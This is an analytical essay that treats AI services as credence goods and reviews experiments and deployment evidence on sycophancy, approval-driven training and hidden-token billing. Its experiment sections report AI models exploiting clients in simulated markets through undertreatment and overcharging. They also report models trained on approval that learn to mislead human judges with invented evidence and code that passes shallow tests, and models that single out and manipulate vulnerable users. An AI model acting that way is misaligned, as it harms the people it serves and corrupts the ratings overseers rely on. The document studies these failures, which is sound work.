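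A more serious weakness is that clients can check much of what AI systems produce. They can run a program to see whether it works, or have a second AI system review an answer in seconds for very little money, whereas seeing a second dentist requires another appointment. Developers can also train on such checks instead of on ratings. Shapira and colleagues note that if the reward comes from a software test or a proof checker and still favours wrong answers, the fault lies in how someone wrote the check, not in people's preferences. For work of this kind, medicine is a poor precedent, and a garage that guarantees its repairs is a better one.

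Easy checks have limits, since a test covers only the cases its writer thought of, and a second system trained on similar ratings may approve the same mistakes. The essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that the client's ignorance is the main obstacle to outsourcing intellectual work, because an expert can deliver something that looks right but has hidden problems. That seems too pessimistic in general, because checking work is often easier than doing it. The argument is most convincing where the client could not say what a correct result would look like.

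Some clients are experts themselves. Athens taxi drivers took apparent locals on shorter detours, and a lawyer who asks an AI system to draft a clause in her own field is in a similar position to those locals. But knowledge may protect clients less than one would hope. Chen and colleagues describe mixed research on patients who are doctors or have doctors in the family, with some studies finding less overtreatment and others only limited effects. And when developers pool ratings for training, a tax adviser's low rating of a wrong answer counts no more than a high rating from a client who believed it, unless the developers give experts' ratings extra weight.

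Finally, the comparison is weak because a conversation with an AI system is logged word for word, while a medical consultation leaves only a few lines in the patient's file. An auditor can also put one question to a system a thousand times, or to several systems at once, for less than it cost to send one patient to 180 dentists. Both differences make overcautious or flattering advice much easier to find than in medicine. But developers hold the logs, and the logs don't show whether the client's rash was serious or what she did next, so an auditor still needs an independent judgment of the case.

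### Where the effect could be stronger than in medicine

Doctors can ignore their scores and refuse a prescription, as one at Kaiser did. Models are less able to resist preference training. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β*d), where *d* is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the training.

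In the tax deduction example, 60 of 100 judges preferred the wrong answer, and *d* was about 0.41. If the model gave that answer 30 per cent of the time before training, it gives it 39 per cent of the time afterwards at a β of 1 and 96 per cent at a β of 10. No clinic turns a 60–40 preference among patients into a rule for every doctor, but training can turn the same modest majority among judges into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

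How often this happens depends on the judges and on the model's starting point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreeable answers was weak in the three sets of training data they examined, and often strongest where agreement was right. If a model almost never gave the wrong answer before training, training also has little to amplify. Developers can also use a penalty on agreement, derived by Shapira and colleagues, that keeps it from rising above its level before training. The risk seems greatest when a developer adds a new source of ratings without such a correction. In its account of its April 2025 update, quoted by Simon Willison, OpenAI describes adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

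A flawed adviser does more harm when it serves more people. Most of the dentists in the Swiss study gave sound advice, so a patient misled by one could usually have got a better answer from another. If a single model advised every patient, a flaw in it could mislead all of them, and asking it again would not provide a second opinion. Comparing patients' ratings would not reveal the flaw either, because no patients would have received better advice. But a developer who found the flaw could correct it for everyone at once, whereas the mistaken dentists would each have to change their minds.

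Professional norms are the remaining difference. In the laboratory, some experts stayed honest throughout even when cheating would have paid better. Anderson and colleagues observe that people trust therapists, coaches and mentors because these advisers are willing to say things their clients do not want to hear. Medical schools and professional bodies teach such norms, and a doctor may lose her licence for breaking them. A model's norms come only from its training data and its developer, and training on approval may weaken them.

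Norms that developers do install may be more dependable than a doctor's, since the same ones apply in every conversation and don't weaken under a heavy workload. But the developer also chooses the norms. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's published April 2025 guidelines for its models listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of their objectives.

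## Controlled experiments on AI services judged by their users

Several experiments test whether AI services fail in the ways that the evidence on mechanics, doctors and teachers suggests. Some place language models in the laboratory market for credence goods. Others vary how accurate or agreeable an AI system's answers are, then compare users' ratings with the results. A few train models on people's approval and check whether the answers improve.

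### Language models as experts for human clients

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the laboratory market of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter online, as a single round for real money. In one version, about 300 people played experts and 305 others played clients. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, played the experts, setting prices and choosing treatments for a person who collected the earnings. Claude was instructed to maximise those earnings, and clients knew that a language model was making the decisions.

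Roughly 70 per cent of the human experts planned to treat and bill every client honestly, although nobody could have punished them for cheating. Claude gave every client the cheap treatment unless liability prevented it, and billed the higher price whenever the rules allowed. The table shows income achieved as a percentage of the most the group could have earned. This income includes the 1.6 that each client who stayed away received, so a market without any trade would still reach 27 per cent. The last column shows the experts' share of the group's income.

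| Rule | Expert | Clients who visited (%) | Income achieved (%) | Experts' share of income (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | People | 66 | 61 | 30 |
| None | Claude | 44 | 37 | 59 |
| Verifiability | People | 66 | 65 | 27 |
| Verifiability | Claude | 52 | 39 | 44 |
| Liability | People | 78 | 84 | 34 |
| Liability | Claude | 78 | 84 | 62 |

When no rules protected them, fewer clients visited Claude than visited a human expert, and they had good reason to stay away. Claude charged 5 for the cheap treatment, which left a client with 5 if her problem was small and −5 if it was large. On average she got nothing, which was less than she would have had by staying home. The person behind Claude still did well, taking a much larger share of a smaller market. A seller who cared only about income would therefore have reason to use such a model.

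Two further versions of Claude received records of 300 earlier decisions, either from markets between language models or from markets between people. The version with human records learned to post equal mark-ups. Under verifiability it charged 4 and 8, a mark-up of 2 on each treatment, and about two thirds of clients visited it, while about half visited the version without records. The version with human records then gave all its clients the cheap treatment. Honest treatment would have left them with 4 on average, but they got 1.

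The theory's assumption that an indifferent expert will be honest held for most human experts but not for a model told to earn money. Under liability, which doesn't depend on that assumption, clients visited Claude as often as they visited people, although Claude usually charged 8 and kept most of the income.

### Disclosing the model's objective

In Erlei's last experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model. Most did, and more did when they could choose the model's objective. The two most popular objectives by far were maximising the expert's own earnings and maximising the joint earnings of expert and client.

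A client who can see that a model maximises joint earnings has good reason to trust it with her problem. Properly treating a large problem creates a joint gain of 4 (a solution worth 10, minus the cost of 6), while undertreating it creates a joint loss of 2, so the model should never undertreat, just as an expert bound by a liability rule cannot. It should not overtreat either, since the expensive treatment wastes 4 on a small problem. It might still overcharge, as experts do under liability, because moving money from client to expert leaves the joint total unchanged.

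The results largely matched this reasoning. When clients could see the models' objectives, experts whose models had joint earnings as an objective took business from both the self-interested models and the human experts, and these markets did better than markets between people. When clients could not see the objectives, the gains disappeared, and experts still had an incentive to use a selfish model.

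In the experiment, the researcher guaranteed that the model's instructions matched the stated objective. Clients would need some outside check before they could rely on a company's statement about its own system, and Erlei suggests that regulation may have to provide one. Instructions that sound honest can also fail to protect clients. In simulated markets with verifiability, Claude experts told to care only about fairness still undertreated about half of the clients with large problems.

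The experiment had only one round, so it could not test the prediction that reputation corrects little. It does bear on the prediction that checks independent of clients' opinions protect them more, because liability and enforced disclosure both worked and clients' own judgment of the expert did not. The experiment is evidence about exploitation, since Claude earned money and nobody rated it.

### Language models on both sides of the market

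In Erlei and Meub's experiment, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, played all four experts and all four clients. Some experts had instructions to maximise their own earnings, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, and some to maximise joint earnings. The rest had no stated aim.

In single-round markets without rules, the experts' average price for the expensive treatment was between 6 and 8, but a cautious client would pay at most 3. Clients visited only when experts had instructions to maximise joint earnings and also charged just 2 for the cheap treatment. With liability, every client visited, whatever the experts' instructions.

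Clients chose poorly when treatments were verifiable. The self-interested experts posted average prices of 5 and 9, a mark-up of 3 on each treatment. In theory, they would treat clients honestly and clients would gain 3 on average, but no client visited them. The experts without a stated aim posted 4 and 7, with mark-ups of 2 and 1, so they earned more by undertreating. Clients could expect to gain only 1 from these experts and should have stayed at home, yet all of them visited, and the experts did plan to undertreat them. Erlei and Meub think the clients distrusted experts who earned the same mark-up on either treatment, but distrust doesn't explain why the same clients accepted experts with an open incentive to cheat. A preference for low prices explains both choices.

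Erlei and Meub then had the same agents interact for 16 rounds and compared the results with those of the human participants in 2011. The table covers markets without rules in which clients could compare prices. Reputation was private, as in the human experiment, and a client who stayed out of the market would have earned 1.6 per round.

| Experts | Undertreatment without reputation (%) | Undertreatment with reputation (%) | Client's earnings per round without reputation | Client's earnings per round with reputation |
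|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2011) | 73 | 64 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated aim | 100 | 87 | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100 | 100 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2 | 5 | 5.55 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.1, joint earnings | 6 | 3 | 6.23 | 6.42 |

Prices fell over the first few rounds, and most clients then entered the market and kept returning. Self-interested experts undertreated nearly every client with a large problem in every round, and clients did not punish them for it. With reputation, clients of these experts earned about half of what they would have by staying out of the market. Reputation did help clients of the experts without a stated aim, partly because those experts undertreated a little less when clients could recognise them.

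This fairly directly supports the prediction that reputation corrects little, since undertreatment by experts without social instructions never fell below 87 per cent. The reputations were private memories, though, and public ratings might work differently. The buyers' fixation on price also matters for anyone who plans to let an AI agent choose a repair shop or an insurance policy. Verifiability improved the human markets when experts competed, but it often made these markets worse.

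Instructions to care about the client nearly eliminated undertreatment but created other problems. Experts who aimed at fairness overtreated more, probably because a successful cheap treatment leaves the client much better off than the expert, while an expensive one brings their earnings closer together. Experts who aimed at joint earnings priced so low that they lost about 1 per round, which no business could sustain. Under verifiability, however, experts with the fairness instruction earned more than the others, so a seller there would have had a commercial reason to choose it. Trade was also more concentrated than in the human markets. An expert with any clients typically had about three of the four, compared with one or two in the human markets, so one dishonest expert could reach most of the market.

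### Agreement with users about their own conduct

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied which answers people approve of when they ask for advice about their own behaviour. They collected answers from 11 language models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and counted how often an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people.

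In one part of the test, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer of every post they chose, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. Another part used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work, and the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of cases.

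That figure counts only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the act. The typical model gave such an answer for only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it endorsed the act in roughly one in ten of all the statements. This is still a lot of approval for forged signatures, but it is less alarming than "nearly half" suggests. Forum votes are also an imperfect standard of right and wrong, although paid raters gave similar results.

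Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI system over eight turns. The table shows the difference between the endorsing and critical versions, in points on seven-point scales.

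| Outcome | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

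Participants also trusted the endorsing version 6 to 9 per cent more in the experiments on tone and on real conflicts. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsing one.

Neither a warm tone nor a label saying whether a person or an AI system wrote the reply changed how much it swayed people's judgment, although participants who thought a person had written it trusted it more. Many described the endorsing replies as objective or fair. These clients misjudged the quality of the service, because they took simple agreement for an impartial opinion.

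The experiments have no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The figures therefore compare an approving adviser with a disapproving one, and some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the approval. In the live chats, only the participant knew the conflict, and some participants may well have been in the right, so an endorsing reply was not necessarily a bad one.

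These findings support the idea that agreement raises ratings. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how sure participants were beforehand, so they could not test the more specific prediction that agreement raises ratings most among clients who are already sure of themselves. None of the personal traits they tested significantly changed the effect of agreement on ratings.

### How much agreement users reward

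Would a developer who pursued ratings gain by making a system ever more agreeable? In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and two sycophantic versions were told to agree with the user, one gently and the other at almost any cost.

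On ordinary knowledge questions, all four versions were right 53 or 54 per cent of the time. They differed when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. By the end, the objective version was still right on 82 per cent of questions, the version without special instructions on 60 per cent, the mildly sycophantic version on 45 per cent, and the strongly sycophantic version on 9 per cent.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than the version without special instructions, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the one without special instructions.

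So users rated the more independent model lower than the ordinary one, but did not rate the more flattering one higher. The ordinary model may already have been agreeable enough. On survey questions with two possible answers, it took the user's stated side 72 per cent of the time, whereas a neutral system would do so about half the time. A developer who followed these ratings would have no reason to build the strongly sycophantic version, but could not use them to detect one that came about by accident, even though that version abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure.

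The accuracy scores come from a different task from the ratings, however. People rated discussions of policy questions, which have no correct answers, so the study does not show anyone preferring a wrong answer to a right one. The instructions also changed both the manner and the substance of the responses, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one. That may be one reason they liked the objective version less, though losing confidence is not obviously bad for them.

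A companion study, however, found no measurable harm from agreeable feedback on an easy task. Another 198 people each wrote two short emails, asked one of the four versions for feedback and revised their drafts. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, against about 9 with the ordinary version, but an AI grader rated the final emails equally good. A difference might appear on harder writing tasks, since people who can already write a competent complaint about noisy neighbours have little to learn from any adviser.

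The two studies bear on the prediction that ratings are right on average but mislead under pressure for approval. They suggest that such pressure would stop raising scores once a system is as agreeable as the ordinary model. That is more reassuring than the possibility that rare, extremely charming answers win ever higher scores, but 200 people in short conversations are a small basis for it.

### Wrong answers and honest refusals

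Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether users are more satisfied when an AI that does not know the answer says so or when it guesses. Their 599 American participants each read 18 questions with AI answers on subjects such as health, law and finance, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Some answers were correct and others were plausible but made up, and four of the five groups also saw some refusals. The researchers checked every correct and made-up answer in advance.

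Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They had some sense that the invented answers were worse, rating them on average about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones and about 0.75 points less satisfying. But invented answers still scored well above refusals without an explanation, which received only about 1.2 points for satisfaction, close to the bottom of the scale.

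These users rate a right guess highest, a wrong guess in the middle and a refusal lowest. A developer who trains a system on such ratings would therefore reward it for guessing rather than admitting ignorance, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

Some refusals explained that the system had found too little information or conflicting information, which reduced users' dissatisfaction with refusals but did not remove it. When 2 of the 18 answers were refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When 4 were refusals, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant. Even with 2 refusals, both explained, average satisfaction over all 18 answers was slightly lower than for a system that never refused (3.21 against 3.38).

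Participants also judged that systems that sometimes refused to answer were no more accurate, when they did answer, than the system that always answered. This fits the prediction that reputation corrects little, because clients gave the systems no credit for refusing, the one habit that would have protected them. It also fits the prediction that effort moves to what the client can see, since clients can see that an answer is missing but can only suspect that one is false.

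Invented answers probably appeal to users less than the experiment suggests. The participants did not choose the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer, whereas someone asking about the dose of her own medicine might prefer a refusal. The system also refused only questions it could have answered, and participants may have sensed this.

### Styles of advice

Users may also prefer a style of explanation that helps them less. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether 40 factual claims were true. Participants gave a first answer and could then ask for advice, which they did 77 per cent of the time. The advice came in eight styles, which included stating the key fact directly, reasoning towards it step by step, and surrounding it with related but distracting detail. Others involved asking questions, leaving out the key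 fact or including absurdities.

Overall, participants were right on 56 per cent of claims before advice and 72 per cent after it. Sabouri and colleagues are inconsistent about which style of advice produced the largest gain. They name the step-by-step style in one place, with a gain of about 22 percentage points, and the direct statement in another. Participants ranked both in the middle of the eight styles. They clearly preferred the style with distracting detail, which they praised as quick and uncomplicated, but its gain of about 10 points was not statistically significant.

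Accuracy rose by 18 points with absurd advice, possibly because the nonsense made people read more carefully, but participants did not rank this style highly. One complained that the advice had a baseball player taking part in underwater ping-pong. Confidence rose with every style, including those that did not improve accuracy, so greater confidence was not a sign of good advice.

The study gave each style its own five claims, the same for everyone, so a style may look helpful because its claims were easier to correct. Participants also agreed only loosely on their rankings. The study is better evidence that preference and accuracy can diverge than it is evidence of which style is best.

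These results partly support the prediction that effort moves to what clients can see, since people valued speed and simplicity, which they could judge at once. But ease does not fully explain their preferences, because the direct statement took them the least time and they ranked it no higher than several slower styles.

### Users' estimates of their own gain

Users can judge an AI service by estimating how much it helped them, as well as by rating it. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in software projects that most of them had known for years. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

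The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval about 2 to 39 per cent). They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

A programmer can check the code by running it, but even after it is delivered, an expert cannot see how long the same task would have taken her without help. She may judge the time saved by how hard she had to work, and an AI tool can make a task feel easier while writing requests, waiting and correcting the results take up time. Students in the physics experiment also judged by effort, but they underrated their active classes because they took the effort as a sign that they were learning little.

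METR's later results point to a speed-up. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, programmers from the original trial finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI (interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower). New recruits were about 4 per cent faster, and their interval also included a slowdown. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

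The 2025 slowdown is therefore little evidence about current tools. The gap between belief and measurement is the more lasting finding, though it comes from only 16 people. If AI now saves experienced programmers about a fifth of their time, their old estimate has become roughly right because the tools improved, which would not mean that programmers had become better judges. The trial is at best suggestive evidence for the prediction that effort moves to what the client can see. It shows that an AI tool can seem to save time while slowing programmers down, but nobody in it trained the tools on programmers' estimates.

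### Training on approval

A much more direct test is to train a model on approval and then measure how well people judge its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues applied preference training to models that answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the true answers.

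After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models defended wrong readings with selective or invented evidence. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed people's simple tests but failed on other cases.

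The most important result is that training on approval changed the answers in ways that made the judges less accurate. A developer could have measured a stable error rate once and allowed for it, but here an error rate measured before the training would have been misleading afterwards. This supports two of the predictions, that effort moves to what judges can see and that their ratings become a poorer guide once an AI is trained to raise them.

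The models were small by today's standards and the judges had little time, so the numbers should not be applied to current systems. With more time or better tools, the judges would presumably have caught more errors. The experiment shows that training can produce deception even when nobody intends it.

In 2024 Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Some of these users were easy to manipulate and gave high ratings to answers that, for instance, encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else.

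Average ratings and routine checks would look good for such a system, because 98 of every 100 users would be well served. The result is the closest experimental support for the prediction about ratings that are right on average, and it also bears somewhat on the prediction about clients who already want a particular answer. A serious limitation is that language models played the users. Real people may be harder to exploit or may stop using a system that harms them.

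### Ratings given after the outcome

Liang and colleagues proposed in *RLHS* that developers collect ratings later, and they also tested the idea. Waiting for real outcomes would make training very slow, so they had a language model simulate them. After a conversation with a shopping assistant, for example, a simulated customer decides whether to buy and learns what she received before rating the assistant. The rest of the training is unchanged.

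An invented example shows why the timing of ratings matters. A customer asks whether a television has a certain feature. The assistant does not know, but half of all such televisions have it. If she rates the answer immediately, she gives 5 for a yes and 3 for being told to check the label, so training on these ratings teaches the assistant to say yes. If she rates it after delivery, a yes earns 5 when the television has the feature and 1 when it does not, or 3 on average. A customer who checked the label is content and gives 4, so training now favors the honest answer.

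Liang and colleagues report that ordinary preference training produced assistants that pleased people at first and then led them to poor choices. Assistants trained on simulated hindsight helped real participants reach their goals more often and earned higher satisfaction, although the training used no real person's hindsight. This suggests that such training can reduce the predicted errors that show up late, at least for purchases whose faults soon become obvious.

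People don't always prefer the advice that helped them most, though, even when they know the outcome. In the study by Sabouri and colleagues, participants learned after every claim whether their answer was right, but when they ranked the eight styles at the end, they still preferred one that had helped them little. They may have been rating how pleasant the advice was to use, which learning the results would not change.

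Simulated hindsight also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the language model that simulates the consequences makes the same error as the assistant about, say, a drug interaction, the simulated patient will feel fine and give a high rating. The method is therefore safest where someone has a reliable record of the results of each choice, as a shop does for its televisions.

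## Evidence from AI systems in use

In the experiments, people mostly rated conversations that researchers had arranged. Companies that run AI services can see what people ask for their own purposes and which answers they approve of. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published some of this evidence, and outside researchers have gathered more by buying AI services and checking the bills.

### Approval in real conversations with Claude

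Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs about their situation, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses that control.

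A small Claude model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe". Sharma and colleagues say that their rates are not precise.

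Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Risk varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health and fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Software conversations made up roughly 40 per cent of use.

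When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was usually because Claude agreed with the user, and seldom because it invented facts outright. Typically, a user wanted Claude to confirm something she already suspected, such as that relatives or colleagues were conspiring against her. Claude confirmed it emphatically, and she built further suspicions on the answer.

To find out how users rated such conversations, the researchers graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-ups with the average for all rated conversations. The last column covers the few conversations in which the user's words suggested that the harm had already happened.

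| What was at risk | Example of a severe case | Thumbs-ups where there was a moderate or severe risk | Thumbs-ups where harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user leaves many of her decisions to Claude | Above average | Well below average |

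Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written for them, then came back to say they regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical remark. Most users who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret and went on believing it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

These ratings partly reflect how the grader identified the cases, since someone who writes "it wasn't me" is unlikely to click thumbs-up and someone who gives thanks is likely to. Even so, users who regretted what they had done could report it with a thumbs-down, while those who had been misled without noticing had no reason to.

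### What a thumbs-up can measure

A thumbs-up means that a user was pleased when she clicked. It is good evidence about things she could see, such as whether a program ran or a translation read well. It is much weaker evidence about people who never click, and it doesn't show what happened to the user afterwards. In the Claude data, each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply pleased her.

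The share of thumbs-ups can depend as much on who clicks as on how satisfied people are. Suppose a service helps 1,000 programmers and 1,000 people who want personal advice, and 900 in each group are satisfied. One satisfied user in 20 clicks thumbs-up, which gives 45 thumbs-ups per group. Of the 100 dissatisfied programmers, 30 are annoyed enough by their failed code to click thumbs-down. Of the 100 people who disliked their advice, 5 click thumbs-down and the rest leave without rating it. Thumbs-ups then make up 60 per cent of the programmers' ratings and 90 per cent of the advice seekers' ratings, although both groups were equally satisfied.

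Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern of ratings in every subject area, so differences between subjects do not explain their result, though differences within a subject still might. For example, users who welcome an overly positive endorsement may click thumbs-up, while those who doubt it may close the window without rating it.

The sample of rated conversations also changes as the models improve. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have been part of the cause. But if better models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people will click thumbs-down over a wrong answer, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones.

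The Claude data cover a huge range of real conversations, but they don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues made that comparison, though only under controlled conditions, and people preferred the endorsing reply. The two kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, which makes each more convincing.

### A preference model trained to be honest

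Developers can train for something other than thumbs-ups from users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers, for instance by asking the system to validate a claim or make a decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The preference model then chose the best answer from larger and larger subsets, which selected more and more strongly for answers it scored highly.

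The share of disempowering answers among the preference model's choices changed little as the number of candidates grew. It would have risen if the model had favoured such answers and fallen if it had disfavoured them. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, stronger selection led a few charming drafts to dominate the choices.

This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer who wants fewer disempowering answers gets little help from a preference model that is indifferent to them. The prompts were artificial, and the grader was noisy, sometimes treating two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues say the true effect may therefore be smaller than they measured. The test also did not cover training directly on users' clicks, which OpenAI had tried the year before.

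### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which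 had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI does not give the weights in its account, but invented numbers show how a useful signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If clicks have a weight of 20 per cent, the honest answer leads by 0.4 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If their weight rises to 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, even though neither signal has changed and each may still be right about most answers.

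The model passed OpenAI's checks before release. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users, and those given the new model seemed to like it. The company judged this test by clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was again measuring user approval, which the model had been partly trained on.

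OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. The company released the model anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' impressions were the closest thing to an independent judgment of quality, and they were a better guide than the users' ratings. User feedback can still be useful. After the release, OpenAI monitored feedback and internal signals, and within two days it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Flattery that a small trial group enjoyed may have become more obvious or tiresome once hundreds of millions of people encountered it, though the company gives no figures. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce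 the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a troubling personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI published this account within a week of the episode, so it doesn't show whether the company kept these promises under commercial pressure.

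In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help with answers users come to regret, but less with the Claude users who never stopped believing what they had heard.

### Billing by the token

Pricing affects what the seller gains from a model's answers. When a service charges by the token, part of the bill is often for text the customer never sees. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and developers usually show the customer only a summary of these steps but charge for all of them. Like a driver paying for a mechanic's hours in a closed workshop, the customer pays for work they can't watch. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of one request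 with 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways a provider could cheat when it bills for reasoning that customers cannot see. It could report more tokens than the model produced, which is overcharging. It could also pad the reasoning with irrelevant or low-effort text, which is closer to overtreatment, since the model produced the tokens but the answer did not need them. Publishing the reasoning would not settle whether a provider had cheated, because few customers could tell which steps a good answer required.

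Even a count of visible text is hard to check. A model can divide the same word into one token or several, so one answer can have several plausible token counts. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* argues that this gives providers a reason to report a higher count, and that charging the same price for every character would remove that reason, since anyone can count characters. A provider could switch while keeping its average profit margin. But it would still earn more from longer answers, so character pricing wouldn't remove the incentive to pad them.

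Researchers have proposed several audits of hidden tokens. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits in advance to a coded record of its reasoning, and an auditor checks the token count and whether samples of the reasoning relate to the answer. Another method uses the question and answer to predict how long the reasoning should have been, and flags bills far from the prediction. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no audit can guarantee an honest count if its evidence comes from the provider, and that customers need proof from a source the provider does not control.

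Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested what sellers charge in practice by sending the same questions to OpenAI's own service and to ten companies that resell access to several developers' models. For GPT-4o, OpenAI and eight of the resellers charged what their published prices implied. The other two resellers charged 7.6 and 62.8 per cent more.

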